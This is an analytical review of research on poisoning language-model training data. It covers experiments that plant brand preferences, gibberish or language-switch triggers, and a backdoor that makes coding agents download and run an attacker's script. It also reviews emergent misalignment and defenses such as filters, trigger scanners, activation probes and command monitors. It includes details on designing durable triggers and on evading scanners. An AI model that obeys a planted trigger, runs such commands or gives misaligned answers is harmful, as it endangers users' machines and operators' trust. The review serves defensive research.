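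Graf and colleagues tested whether the kind of text an attacker could post as a comment would affect a model. They planted a preference for one company over its rival, such as Citroën over Renault, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to a sentence favoring the planted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised this score by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data then removed most of the increase. The smallest model kept about 40% of it (7.4 points out of 18.6), while the 709-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models kept less than 15%.

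Hu and colleagues planted the backdoor that runs an attacker's command on the user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into command-line agents. The post-training had all three stages: fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, DPO on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 checkable tasks.

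The team tested two types of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's request without further action by the attacker. The table gives the average attack success rate after all post-training, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned.

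| Parameters | File path, at least one success in 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, at least one success in 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Post-training did not remove the file-path backdoor from the largest model. The 32-attempt rate averaged 30.2% before fine-tuning, then was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It was low at first because the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Fine-tuning on clean data taught the model to act as an agent, which also made the backdoor usable.

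Each average is based on three training runs that differed only in their random seed, and the results varied widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The lowest of these was below the 0.6-billion-parameter model's highest result, 30.6%.

The controls that Hu and colleagues report for the file-path trigger also leave out setup requests with a different path. Models trained without poison never produced the command, and when the team removed the rare string from its test prompts, poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. But the file-path prompts were all requests to set something up, for which downloading and running a script is a natural response. Part of the 92.7% might therefore be a response to the type of request and not to the company's name. A backdoor triggered by the type of request would be easier for testers to find by accident.

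At lower doses the backdoor mostly disappeared. In one run with 2,500 documents, the rare string reached 1.4% with 32 attempts per prompt, which corresponds to 0.07% of single attempts. All five runs with 250 documents scored zero, including one that used the file-path trigger in the largest model. The team did not test that combination of model and trigger at any dose between 250 documents and the full dose.

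### What could explain the disagreement

The two experiments differ in so many ways that neither refutes the other.

| | Brand preference | Command-running backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None | File path or rare string |
| Measure | Which of two sentences is more probable | Whether the command appears in the output |
| Pretraining data | 40 tokens per parameter | 100 billion tokens at every size |
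| Distinct poisoned texts | 40 for each pair of companies | About 500,000 |
| Post-training | Supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning |

Dose can't explain much of it. Both teams poisoned up to 0.1% of the tokens, or about 52 million tokens for the largest brand-preference model and 100 million for the agents. Graf and colleagues also tried doses 10 and 100 times smaller. In their largest model, the shift that remained after fine-tuning was 2.3 points at the lowest dose, 3.3 at the middle one and 2.6 at the highest. If more poison made the preference more durable, the remaining shift should have risen with the dose.

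The behavior that survived went through more post-training stages, so the number of stages doesn't explain the difference. The content of those stages may still matter, though neither team tested this. Fine-tuning for general conversation might include balanced answers to questions about products, whereas an agent's training data would seldom mention the company path, and probably never alongside a correction.

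The lack of a trigger does not by itself explain why the opinion about car makers was lost, even though ordinary text can contradict such an opinion. Zhang and colleagues planted the same kind of preference without a trigger, and in larger models it survived both fine-tuning and DPO. Graf and colleagues took their company pairs from that experiment. Having a trigger does not guarantee survival either, since the jailbreak backdoor had one and did not survive.

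That earlier experiment also weakens the idea that the results differ because of how they were measured, since it too compared the probabilities of two sentences. Measurement does exaggerate the contrast. The middle-sized agent had a 10.9% chance of success per attempt, but it succeeded on 51.9% of prompts when allowed 32 attempts. The largest agent, however, produced the command in half of its single attempts, and that effect would remain under any measure.

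There is better evidence that the way the poison is written affects whether the behavior survives, because Hu and colleagues varied it while holding the payload and post-training fixed. Most of their results come from documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose. When they used sample conversations instead, the largest model's success rate with the file-path trigger fell from 92.7% to 3.2%, with 32 attempts in both cases. They suspect that prose teaches the model something like a fact, which later training does not contradict, while a sample conversation teaches a habit that later conversations overwrite.

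The brand-preference poison consisted of questions and answers, which resembles the weaker design. It was also far more repetitive, with only 40 distinct examples for each pair of companies, so the largest model must have trained on each one more than 20,000 times at the highest dose. Format and variety together could plausibly explain much of the disagreement, though the evidence on format comes from a single payload and nobody has isolated the effect of variety. Format alone can't explain it, since gibberish taught through sample conversations survived in the 2024 experiment.

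### Whether larger models hold on to poison more firmly

Model size matters because commercial models are much larger than any tested in these studies. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their largest one, since success rose steadily with size and showed no sign of levelling off. *Sleeper Agents* also suggests that larger models are more vulnerable. In the 2024 pretraining experiments, however, only the prompt-stealing backdoor clearly grew stronger with size, and the brand preference faded more in larger models.

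The upward trend is less certain than it looks in the table of averages. In additional runs with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the 32-attempt success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from one run, and the amount of clean text differed between runs. Still, 20.8% is more than double the rate in any of the three main runs of the middle-sized model at the full dose. Chance evidently strongly affects whether this backdoor takes hold, and three runs at each size are few for establishing a trend.

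The downward trend has weaknesses too. The remaining brand preference was slightly larger at 1.3 billion parameters than at 709 million. The test also used only 20 held-out pairs of sentences for each pair of companies, so a remaining shift of two or three points may not differ meaningfully from zero. But the larger models did lose most of a shift that had been about as strong as in the smaller ones.

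Both trends could be real. Larger models learn more efficiently from clean examples as well as poisoned ones, so a larger model might unlearn a planted behavior more completely if post-training covers that kind of behavior, but learn the poison better and keep it if post-training doesn't. This explanation would fit both the jailbreak backdoors that preference training removed at every size up to 8 billion parameters and the command-running backdoor that grew with model size. It fits *Sleeper Agents* less well, because safety training failed there even in large models. It remains a guess until someone plants both kinds of behavior in the same models and gives them the same post-training.

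If the guess is right, later training is most likely to remove the payloads that developers already train against. An attacker who wanted many systems to fail would have little need for those. The attacker could instead plant a disruptive command or a refusal to work, which training focused on offensive or dangerous answers may not penalize.

All the tests of pretraining poison described here were far below production scale. The largest model that went from poisoned pretraining through complete agent training had 4 billion parameters, and its DPO stage took 25 minutes. Commercial developers probably train for much longer at these stages, which could weaken a backdoor further. Many also add a midtraining phase between pretraining and post-training, in which they give extra weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how this phase would affect poison. If the poisoned pages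 count as low quality, midtraining would act as a long period of clean training, but if some pass as high quality, the model would see them late in training and more often.

Outside researchers can't easily close this gap, because few can afford to pretrain a model of commercial size. Developers could close it at little extra cost. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their large pretraining runs, at several doses, and check which still work in the finished model.

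## How much harm could a planted behavior do?

A backdoor that survives training may still do little harm. Skeptics point out that the behaviors planted so far are narrow. The models produce nonsense, switch languages or repeat one command. Nothing in the experiments resembles an AI system that works cleverly against its owner. Souly and colleagues say they explored only a "narrow subset" of backdoors.

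The objection describes the experiments accurately, but even a simple planted behavior can stop a system from working. The harm depends on what the system was doing and how long it stays down.

### The payloads so far

The table lists the payloads from least to most harmful, based on the harm a single incident could do. This order reflects judgment rather than measured harm.

| Payload | Stage at which researchers planted it | What happens when it works |
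|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Pretraining | The answer is useless, and obviously so |
| Switch of language | Resumed pretraining, and fine-tuning | The answer makes sense, but the user or the software may be unable to read it |
| Shifted preference | Pretraining | Users get slanted recommendations, with no trigger |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Fine-tuning (a pretraining version did not survive) | Someone who knows the trigger gets help that the model should refuse |
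| Insecure code | Fine-tuning | Software acquires flaws that an attacker can exploit later |
| Fixed command | Pretraining | The attacker's program runs on the user's machine |

Gibberish is mild enough that Zhang and colleagues imagine a publisher using it legitimately, by putting the trigger on its own pages so that an assistant that reads them produces nothing usable. Souly and colleagues see the language switch as a sign that more potent attacks are possible, because it changes the output in a chosen way instead of making it unusable.

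There may be one real case of harmful compliance planted through public text. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) say that a security researcher placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. They say users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. Their source is an article the researcher co-wrote, so the case needs independent confirmation.

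The order changes for synchronized failure, where gibberish and the fixed command matter most. Gibberish moves up from the bottom of the table because every affected request fails. Harmful compliance ranks high in the table because of what one malicious user might do with it, but everyone else's assistant keeps working. A shifted preference has no trigger, so an attacker can't time it. Insecure code could also matter if flaws built up unnoticed in many programs and an attacker exploited them all in the same week.

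### What a fixed command can and cannot do

The command that Hu and colleagues planted makes the computer download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. The model learns only to produce that command. It doesn't inspect the computer, pick a target or try something else if the download fails.

The script can do all of those things, and the attacker can rewrite it at any time after the model's release. Someone who planted the text without knowing which companies would use the model could decide a year later whether the script should copy files, delete them or wait. The payload is simple because the attacker does the planning, so its simplicity does little to limit the harm.

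For this to work, the model has to reproduce the command accurately. Hu and colleagues asked another language model to check the commands that their poisoned agents had produced. It judged that 98.5% of those that followed the file-path trigger, and 93.7% of those that followed the rare string, would download and run the script. The team scored only the text of the commands, so the experiment doesn't show how far such a script would get inside a company's network.

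An attacker who plants a fixed command has to choose its web address before training and keep control of that address until the trigger appears, perhaps years later. If the hosting company closes the site, or network operators block the address, the backdoor becomes harmless in every system at once. The backdoor also does nothing in an agent that can't reach the open internet.

Hu and colleagues also say they have not shown that poison can durably plant a payload that the model composes on the spot, such as a command adapted to the machine it will run on. They have not shown this for triggers that need more than string matching either. After fine-tuning, their file-path trigger worked about as often on paths absent from the poisoned documents as on paths that were in them, but every path contained the company's name, so matching that name would have been enough. The extension of their attack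 that worries them most is a coding agent that inserts subtle flaws tailored to each program, and they leave open whether anyone could plant that behavior as durably.

### Broader behavior from narrow training

The best reason to doubt that a planted behavior must stay narrow is that models sometimes generalize beyond their training examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code without being asked to, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

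The team fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them eight general questions. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture and the prompt asked for the answer in a programming format, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without that request, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. Nobody had designed a trigger, but the models misbehaved when the prompt resembled the insecure code in their training data.

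Another of their experiments suggests that a topic can act as a trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered normally when asked how to make a quick buck, but gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry. It also gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a question about boredom on a fishing trip, but never to the same question about a road trip.

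Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, claims more directly that models respond to a trigger's meaning. In this single-author study, a model learned to misbehave after a certain formatting instruction. Reworded versions still worked about half as often as the original, but they kept its two formatting tags. In a second test with a phrase about a duck, all the variants kept the word "duck". String matching could explain both results. The maritime question is better evidence that models respond to meaning, since it mentions neither fish nor food.

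The training data doesn't have to contain harmful answers either. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) describes poisoned examples that paired harmful requests ending in a trigger word with the one-word answer "Sure". After training on about 50 of these, open Llama models continued past "Sure" and supplied the harmful content in up to about 80% of tests. GPT-3.5 tended to stop after "Sure".

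The researchers in all three studies wrote the fine-tuning data themselves rather than poisoning the web. In the first two, bad examples made up a large part of that data. The models' misbehavior was alarming text, which falls far short of organized sabotage. After Dubiński and colleagues trained their insecure-code model on 10,000 helpful conversations, its rate of misaligned answers to the programming-style prompt fell to 0.41%.

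Evidence that pretraining text can plant a broad tendency to misbehave is weaker. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without invented documents about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The documents raised the share of bad choices from 45% to 51% in scenarios they covered, but had no effect in others. After post-training, the model trained on the documents made fewer bad choices than one trained without them.

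The added documents made up about 1% of the training data, or 5.5 billion tokens, roughly 13,000 times the amount that planted the gibberish backdoor. Tice and colleagues report that adding such documents in other ways left a lasting increase in the tendency to choose badly, but a general tendency like this has no trigger.

*Winter Soldier*, by Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), shows that pretraining poison can teach models secret responses that appear nowhere in the training data, though each response was still a fixed reply to a fixed prompt. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The researchers wanted to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained on it.

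Banerjee and Aarne put "sophisticated secret loyalties" at the far end of the range. A model with such a loyalty would scheme for the attacker in all sorts of situations, without needing a trigger. In June 2026 they judged that current models lacked the awareness and agency for this but might acquire them soon. An attacker would also have to get the loyalty into the model, and the pretraining experiments give little evidence that scattered web pages could do this.

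### What limits the damage

Once a trigger fires, an agent can cause harm by doing something destructive or by no longer doing its job. The two kinds of harm require different protections.

Hu and colleagues recommend several protections against destructive actions. Operators can run the agent in a sandbox, which is an isolated environment. They can give it only the access its task requires, restrict it to a list of approved commands, or have a person or a separate program check risky commands before they run. These measures work whatever the trigger is, because the agent must still issue a command to do the damage. For example, a poisoned agent that can only edit a delivery schedule cannot delete the customer database.

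Human approval is probably the weakest of these. People who approve hundreds of routine commands a day stop reading them, and agents routinely download and run setup scripts. The attacker also needs only one approval on each machine, after which the script can keep working even if the operator removes the model.

When an agent produces gibberish, a sandbox prevents the output from damaging anything, but the work still doesn't get done. The harm then depends on how soon operators notice, whether people can take over and how quickly another model can replace the broken one. Gibberish is easy to notice. Banerjee and Aarne add that companies already prepare well for outages, because an outage directly costs them revenue. That is a good reason to expect most such failures to be short, but a company usually prepares for its own outage assuming that everyone else's systems are running.

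### The same gibberish in two jobs

Suppose a delivery company uses the same backdoored model in a chat assistant that answers customers' questions and in an agent that assigns parcels to drivers. The trigger is something present in every request, such as the date, and both systems produce only gibberish while it is present. The figures that follow are illustrative assumptions.

The company works ten hours a day, and the assistant receives 1,000 questions an hour. When it fails, half the customers find the answer elsewhere or give up. The other half phone the company, and each call costs $5 in staff time.

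The agent assigns 1,000 parcels an hour. After a one-hour outage, drivers catch up that evening for $2 per parcel in overtime. If the outage lasts all day, staff assign 2,000 of the 10,000 parcels by hand, and each of the other 8,000 costs $20 in refunds and redelivery. If rival carriers are working normally, they can take 6,000 of those for an extra $5 each.

| | One hour | One day |
|---|---|---|
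| Chat assistant | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Dispatch agent, rival carriers working | $2,000 | $70,000 |
| Dispatch agent, every carrier affected | $2,000 | $160,000 |

An hour of gibberish costs about the same whether it comes from the assistant or the dispatch agent. A day of it costs ten times as much as an hour for the assistant, but 35 to 80 times as much for the dispatch agent, because the company can no longer catch up. The company's loss for the day more than doubles when the failure is simultaneous, because the carriers it would have turned to are also down.

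The limits on damage matter just as much. If staff could assign four-fifths of the parcels by hand, the day would cost $40,000 even with every carrier down. If engineers could switch to an unaffected model within two hours and drivers could still catch up, it would cost about $4,000. The payload is identical in all these cases, so its crudeness is a poor guide to the size of the loss.

Money is also the wrong measure of harm for some systems. A late parcel can be refunded, but a hospital whose agents order medicines or assign beds might not be able to make up for a lost hour. A halt in payments could disrupt even businesses that use no AI. People who take the risk seriously have such cases in mind. A backdoor that only makes models produce gibberish would be enough to cause them if the organizations no longer had staff who could do the work.

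It is unclear how many have reached that point. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. But employees can use an AI assistant often without depending on it, and can usually carry on without it if it starts producing nonsense.

Replacing the model is also not always enough. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent in 2028 that Chinese intelligence has poisoned to write subtle flaws into American software. When the poisoning is discovered nine months later, companies and government agencies can no longer trust any of the code the agent wrote, so even after withdrawing it they have to rebuild years of work. The attackers in this scenario have also broken into the developer's internal systems, and their plan depends on flaws tailored to each program. Hu and colleagues have not shown that anyone can plant that kind of payload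 through pretraining.

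## Can developers filter out the poison or find the backdoor?

A planted behavior can do harm only if nobody finds it first. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned text before the developer inspects the training data and the model trained on it, so the developer can adapt to text that the attacker can no longer change. Hu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, are less confident about inspecting the data. They argue that when a small amount of poison is enough to plant a behavior, a filter needs "near-perfect recall", meaning it must catch almost every poisoned document.

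Developers benefit from moving after the attacker, because they can run a better filter invented next year over pages the attacker posted this year. But that filter may not protect the next model, since the attacker can read about it and post different text before the next crawl. Moving second also helps only if developers look for the poison or backdoor before the trigger appears.

### How good a filter has to be

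In the gibberish experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents worked and 100 did not. Suppose a developer runs a poison filter after the ordinary quality filters, and that it has the same chance of catching each poisoned document. If *n* documents reach the filter and *T* of them would be too few to plant the backdoor, the developer is safe when

```
share of poison the filter catches ≥ 1 − T/n
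```

The table shows how many poisoned documents would be left on average.

| Poisoned documents reaching the filter | Left if it catches 60% | Left if it catches 95% | Left if it catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100 | about 13 | about 3 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 250 | 50 |
| 50,000 | 20,000 | 2,500 | 500 |

A mediocre filter can therefore stop an attacker who plants only the minimum number of documents needed. If the attacker plants 5,000, a filter that catches 95% of them leaves 250, which is enough for the attack to work, while one that catches 99% leaves 50, which is too few. If the attacker plants 50,000, the filter would have to catch 99.8% to leave only 100. Hu and colleagues are therefore right about attackers who can plant far more than the minimum.

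Planting more documents to make up for filtering takes much more work, though. Based on estimates by Graf and colleagues, placing 250 documents through web comments takes about 6,500 comments on 190,000 randomly chosen pages, even if each short comment counts as a full document. A filter that catches 95% raises this to 130,000 comments on 3.8 million pages, and one that catches 99% raises it to 650,000 comments on 19 million pages. Graf and colleagues think automated posting can reach at most about a million pages, so a filter could be well short of perfect and still make an attack through web comments infeasible.

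A filter also seems to need less than "near-perfect recall" to greatly weaken the command-running backdoor. In single runs with the rare-string trigger, cutting the poison from about 500,000 documents to 50,000 lowered the 32-attempt success rate from 20.0% to 0.8%. A filter that caught 90% of the poison would have had the same effect. It would not have removed the backdoor completely, and a filter might have to catch more of the poison to counter the file-path trigger, which was much stronger at the full dose.

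All of this assumes that filters miss documents at random, which is probably wrong. One attacker's documents tend to resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A filter that recognizes 19 out of 20 kinds of poison catches 95% on average, but 250 documents of the kind it misses are enough for an attack, while 5,000 of any other kind achieve nothing. The attacker's success then depends on finding a kind the filter misses, and adding more documents hardly helps.

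The resemblance also helps the developer. In the gibberish experiments, every poisoned document contained the trigger string, so anyone who recognized one could have found the rest with a simple search. Such a search would not work against poison like Bouaziz and colleagues used, because they planted secret responses without putting the trigger in the training data. The documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues state the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose. They are hard to distinguish from other technical text, but anyone who read one closely would learn both the trigger and the payload.

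### What false alarms cost

A filter that catches more poison usually also discards more clean text. The largest model in the gibberish experiment trained on enough text to fill about 155 million documents of the same length as the poisoned ones. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of them would discard about 1.5 million clean documents. Even if it caught 95% of 250 poisoned documents, only about one in 6,500 flagged documents would be poisoned.

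There would be too many flagged documents for any team to read in search of the attack, but the developer can throw them all away. Ordinary curation already discards most web text. When Graf and colleagues ran pages with comment sections through their filters, about 94% were discarded. If a poison filter wrongly removed 5% of the remaining pages, the share kept would fall from 5.5% to 5.2%.

The losses would do more harm if they were concentrated in one kind of text. A filter that flagged any page with instructions to download and run a script would also remove many legitimate installation guides, which coding agents need to learn from.

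Filtering also takes computation. If a language model processes every document, the amount depends largely on the model's size. By a common rule of thumb, training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing that token with a model of the same size. A filter model one-tenth the size of the model being trained would therefore add about 3% to the computation needed for pretraining.

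The catch rates in the table are assumptions. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested defenses on fine-tuning data. Two kinds of filter removed every example of an attack built on a conspicuous string, with false-alarm rates of 0% and 6%. A different kind of poisoned data got past 11 data-level defenses, but in that setting the attacker controlled much of the fine-tuning set, which is far more control than someone who can only post text on the web has.

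### Choosing sources and rewriting text

Developers can also reduce poison without recognizing it. Hu and colleagues recommend favoring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight, although they did not test either measure. A developer that trained on a random tenth of the anonymous web would remove about 90% of the poison there, whatever it looked like, but would also lose 90% of the clean text.

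Blocking a particular route is easier. Few pages have comment sections, so a developer could strip comments from web pages and lose little data. That wouldn't stop an attacker who runs websites. To defend against that attacker, a developer would need some record of who publishes a site and how long it has existed.

Rewriting pages with a language model before training also works like a filter. Judging by the survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured, it removes 98.8% of gibberish poison and keeps the clean pages, though in different words. But it also preserves most plain claims, so it may work worst against documents that state a backdoor's rule in prose, the more dangerous of the two designs.

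### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Standard tests of a trained model's abilities reveal almost nothing about whether it was poisoned. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. Auditors therefore have to search for the trigger or some other trace of the poisoning.

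*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests how well auditors can find a backdoor without the training data or a clean model for comparison. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, by fine-tuning them on data that was 1% to 10% poisoned examples. The auditor has the model's weights (its parameters) and knows what kind of misbehavior to look for, such as compliance with harmful requests, but doesn't know the trigger or whether the model is poisoned.

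Three methods searched for a trigger by calculating which changes to a prompt would make the misbehavior more likely. None ever found the planted trigger. Instead, they found other strings that got past the model's safety training without using the backdoor.

A cruder approach did better. The team inserted each of about 24,000 words and word fragments into some 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the misbehavior followed. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective, but the team knew the trigger and had put it on the list. An auditor who didn't know it could search for a one-word trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but a two-word trigger drawn from the same list would have about 576 million possible combinations.

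No method in *ToxScreen* reliably found every backdoor. Hughes and colleagues noticed that poisoned models became easier to jailbreak in general, and they suggest treating this as a warning sign even if the trigger stays unknown. They did not train any models to produce gibberish, so it is unclear whether a model poisoned to do that would show the same sign.

### Recovering the trigger from the model's memory

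Language models memorize some of their training data, and auditors can use this to shorten the list of candidate triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), describes a scanner that assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the payload.

The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects what it writes under 510 settings. Poisoned models often respond with poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then scores strings that recur in this text for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its answers become more predictable, and they differ sharply from its usual answers. The scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behavior changes.

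The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It did better than two other scanners on all four model families in the comparison. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because other strings can often set off the backdoor too. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. One scan for insecure code found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

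It is uncertain how well the scanner would work on poison from the web. The researchers assumed that models learned their backdoors in fine-tuning, which uses a small dataset in chat format, and the scanner begins by prompting the model in that format. A model might not memorize a few hundred web pages among 155 million well enough for the scanner to retrieve them. Even for a fine-tuned backdoor, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence that the model had memorized the poison.

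Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and recommends it as one of several layers of defense. The planted command is a fixed response, but gibberish varies and makes the output less predictable, whereas one of the signs the scanner looks for is more predictable output. A developer could easily add a test for gibberish, but the published results don't cover it.

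The scanner also needs the model's weights, so a company that only rents access to a model can't use it. The developer is in the best position because it has both the weights and the training data. It could search the data for the scanner's ten best candidate strings. A string that appeared in a few hundred strange documents from unrelated websites, and nowhere else, would be strong evidence of an attack. Anthropic's argument relies on this practical advantage, but most detection research doesn't test it, because that research assumes an outside auditor who never sees the data.

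### Looking inside the model

Other methods examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take these numbers as input, to detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives their AUROC as above 99%, which means a probe would score a random case of imminent misbehavior higher than a random ordinary case more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes worked even though their training examples didn't contain the trigger.

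Such a probe can detect a backdoor as it activates, even if no one has found the trigger. But *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that this result may not hold for other model families or for backdoors designed to evade the probe.

To examine a model before release, auditors need a way to find suspicious prompts. In 2024, a public competition asked entrants to recover the triggers of several poisoned models, and Haselhorst and colleagues reused two of these models to test a newer method. They fine-tune a second model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the second model learns the suspect model's normal behavior but not the backdoor. They then run both models on a broad set of other prompts and look for the ones on which their activations differ most.

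This set contained 518 groups of ten prompts. For each suspect model, the team scored how well the ten highest-ranked groups pointed to the hidden behavior, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The eight backdoored models scored between about 0.3 and 0.8, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. Reading the top groups would often have given an auditor a useful hint. However, the team had deliberately included some groups on topics close to the triggers, expecting that any large collection would contain such groups. Prompts close in meaning to a trigger are easier to find if the trigger is a topic than if it is a meaningless string.

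Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make a backdoor harder to scan for by training it to respond only to the exact trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tested their method against an attacker who knew how it worked and controlled the suspect model's training. They found that this attacker could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. An attacker who can only post web pages doesn't control the training procedure or the finished model, and would probably find it even harder to evade either method.

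Other tools are less effective against triggers defined by meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known bad action to the situation that triggers it, such as a particular year. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. An auditor can test the trigger by trying it, so a wrong answer wastes little time.

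### Backdoors from pretraining

Most of these methods have been tested only on backdoors that researchers planted during fine-tuning, while an outsider's web pages would enter during pretraining. *Gaperon* (2025) helps to close this gap. Its developers trained a family of English and French language models and put harmless triggers in the pretraining data, which make the models switch to French or German, so that other researchers could practice on them.

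*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* traced the trigger in these models to particular attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. The models also use many of these heads to keep track of which language they are writing in. When the researchers listed the most important heads for each task, 18% to 43% of all the heads on the two lists appeared on both. A backdoor that shares parts with normal behavior may be harder to isolate than a separate one, and it is also hard to remove without damaging the model.

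Recognizing a triggered prompt may still be easy. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and the same kind of language-switching trigger. It broke down their activations into simpler features, some of which separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. The features that detected the trigger did not always control the response to it, but switching off certain other features suppressed the change of language. But the researchers already knew the trigger, so these results explain how a backdoor works more than they show that an auditor could find an unknown one.

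Developers might be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown. This method disturbs a model's activations to provoke bad behavior, then trains that behavior away. Developers still have to specify which behavior to train away.

### Why poisoning can't keep a trigger rule secret

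A trigger can be a rule that covers an unlimited number of inputs, such as every sentence in a certain style. Blocking individual inputs is then useless, so the defender must work out the rule. If attackers could make such rules as hard to reconstruct as a cryptographic key, defenders would have a serious problem.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that they can't do this through the labels of poisoned examples, meaning the marks that tell the model which inputs should trigger the payload. For the attack to work, ordinary training on a certain number of labeled examples must be enough to teach the model the rule. A defender who has equally many labeled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognizes triggers just as well. Its error rate is limited by the backdoor's own:

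```
P(reconstructed rule is wrong) ≤
    P(backdoor fails to fire | trigger) × P(trigger)
  + P(backdoor fires | no trigger) × P(no trigger)
```

A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore too hard for the poisoned model to learn. Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, using two rules, each depending on a secret key. With the simpler key, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. With a key designed to be cryptographically hard to recover, neither the attack nor the reconstruction did better than chance.

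The proof covers how to reconstruct a rule, but not how to discover that a backdoor exists. Kaneko notes that a defender might get examples of triggers from red teaming, in which testers attack the model on purpose, or from analyzing an incident. In the second case, the backdoor has already fired at least once, so the result suggests that developers could quickly learn to block further triggers but offers no protection against the first failure. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit a model's weights directly, and other researchers have built backdoors this way that do keep their key hidden.

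### Checking what the agent does

Since nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run. These checks matter most for the file-path trigger, because an operator can't remove ordinary file paths from users' requests without making the agent less useful.

If a trigger makes an agent attempt a forbidden command whenever it receives a certain kind of request, a perfect monitor blocks every attempt, but the work still doesn't get done. The operator at least learns immediately that something is wrong and which requests cause it, and can send those requests to an unpoisoned model if one is available.

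## Would one trigger make many systems fail at the same time?

An undetected backdoor causes a synchronized failure only if it is in many deployed systems, its trigger reaches them within a short period, and most of them respond. Researchers usually test one model at a time and put the trigger into the prompt themselves, so they mainly measure whether a model responds.

### Could the same pages poison several developers' models?

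Developers' training sets overlap mainly because so much of their text comes from one archive, Common Crawl. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) examines seven of the largest and most popular open training sets, all of which draw on it. Developers also mix these sets. *SmolLM2* (2025), a paper on a small open model, found that 60% FineWeb-Edu (the educational part of FineWeb) and 40% DCLM worked well together. A poisoned page that passed either set's filters could reach a model trained on that mixture.

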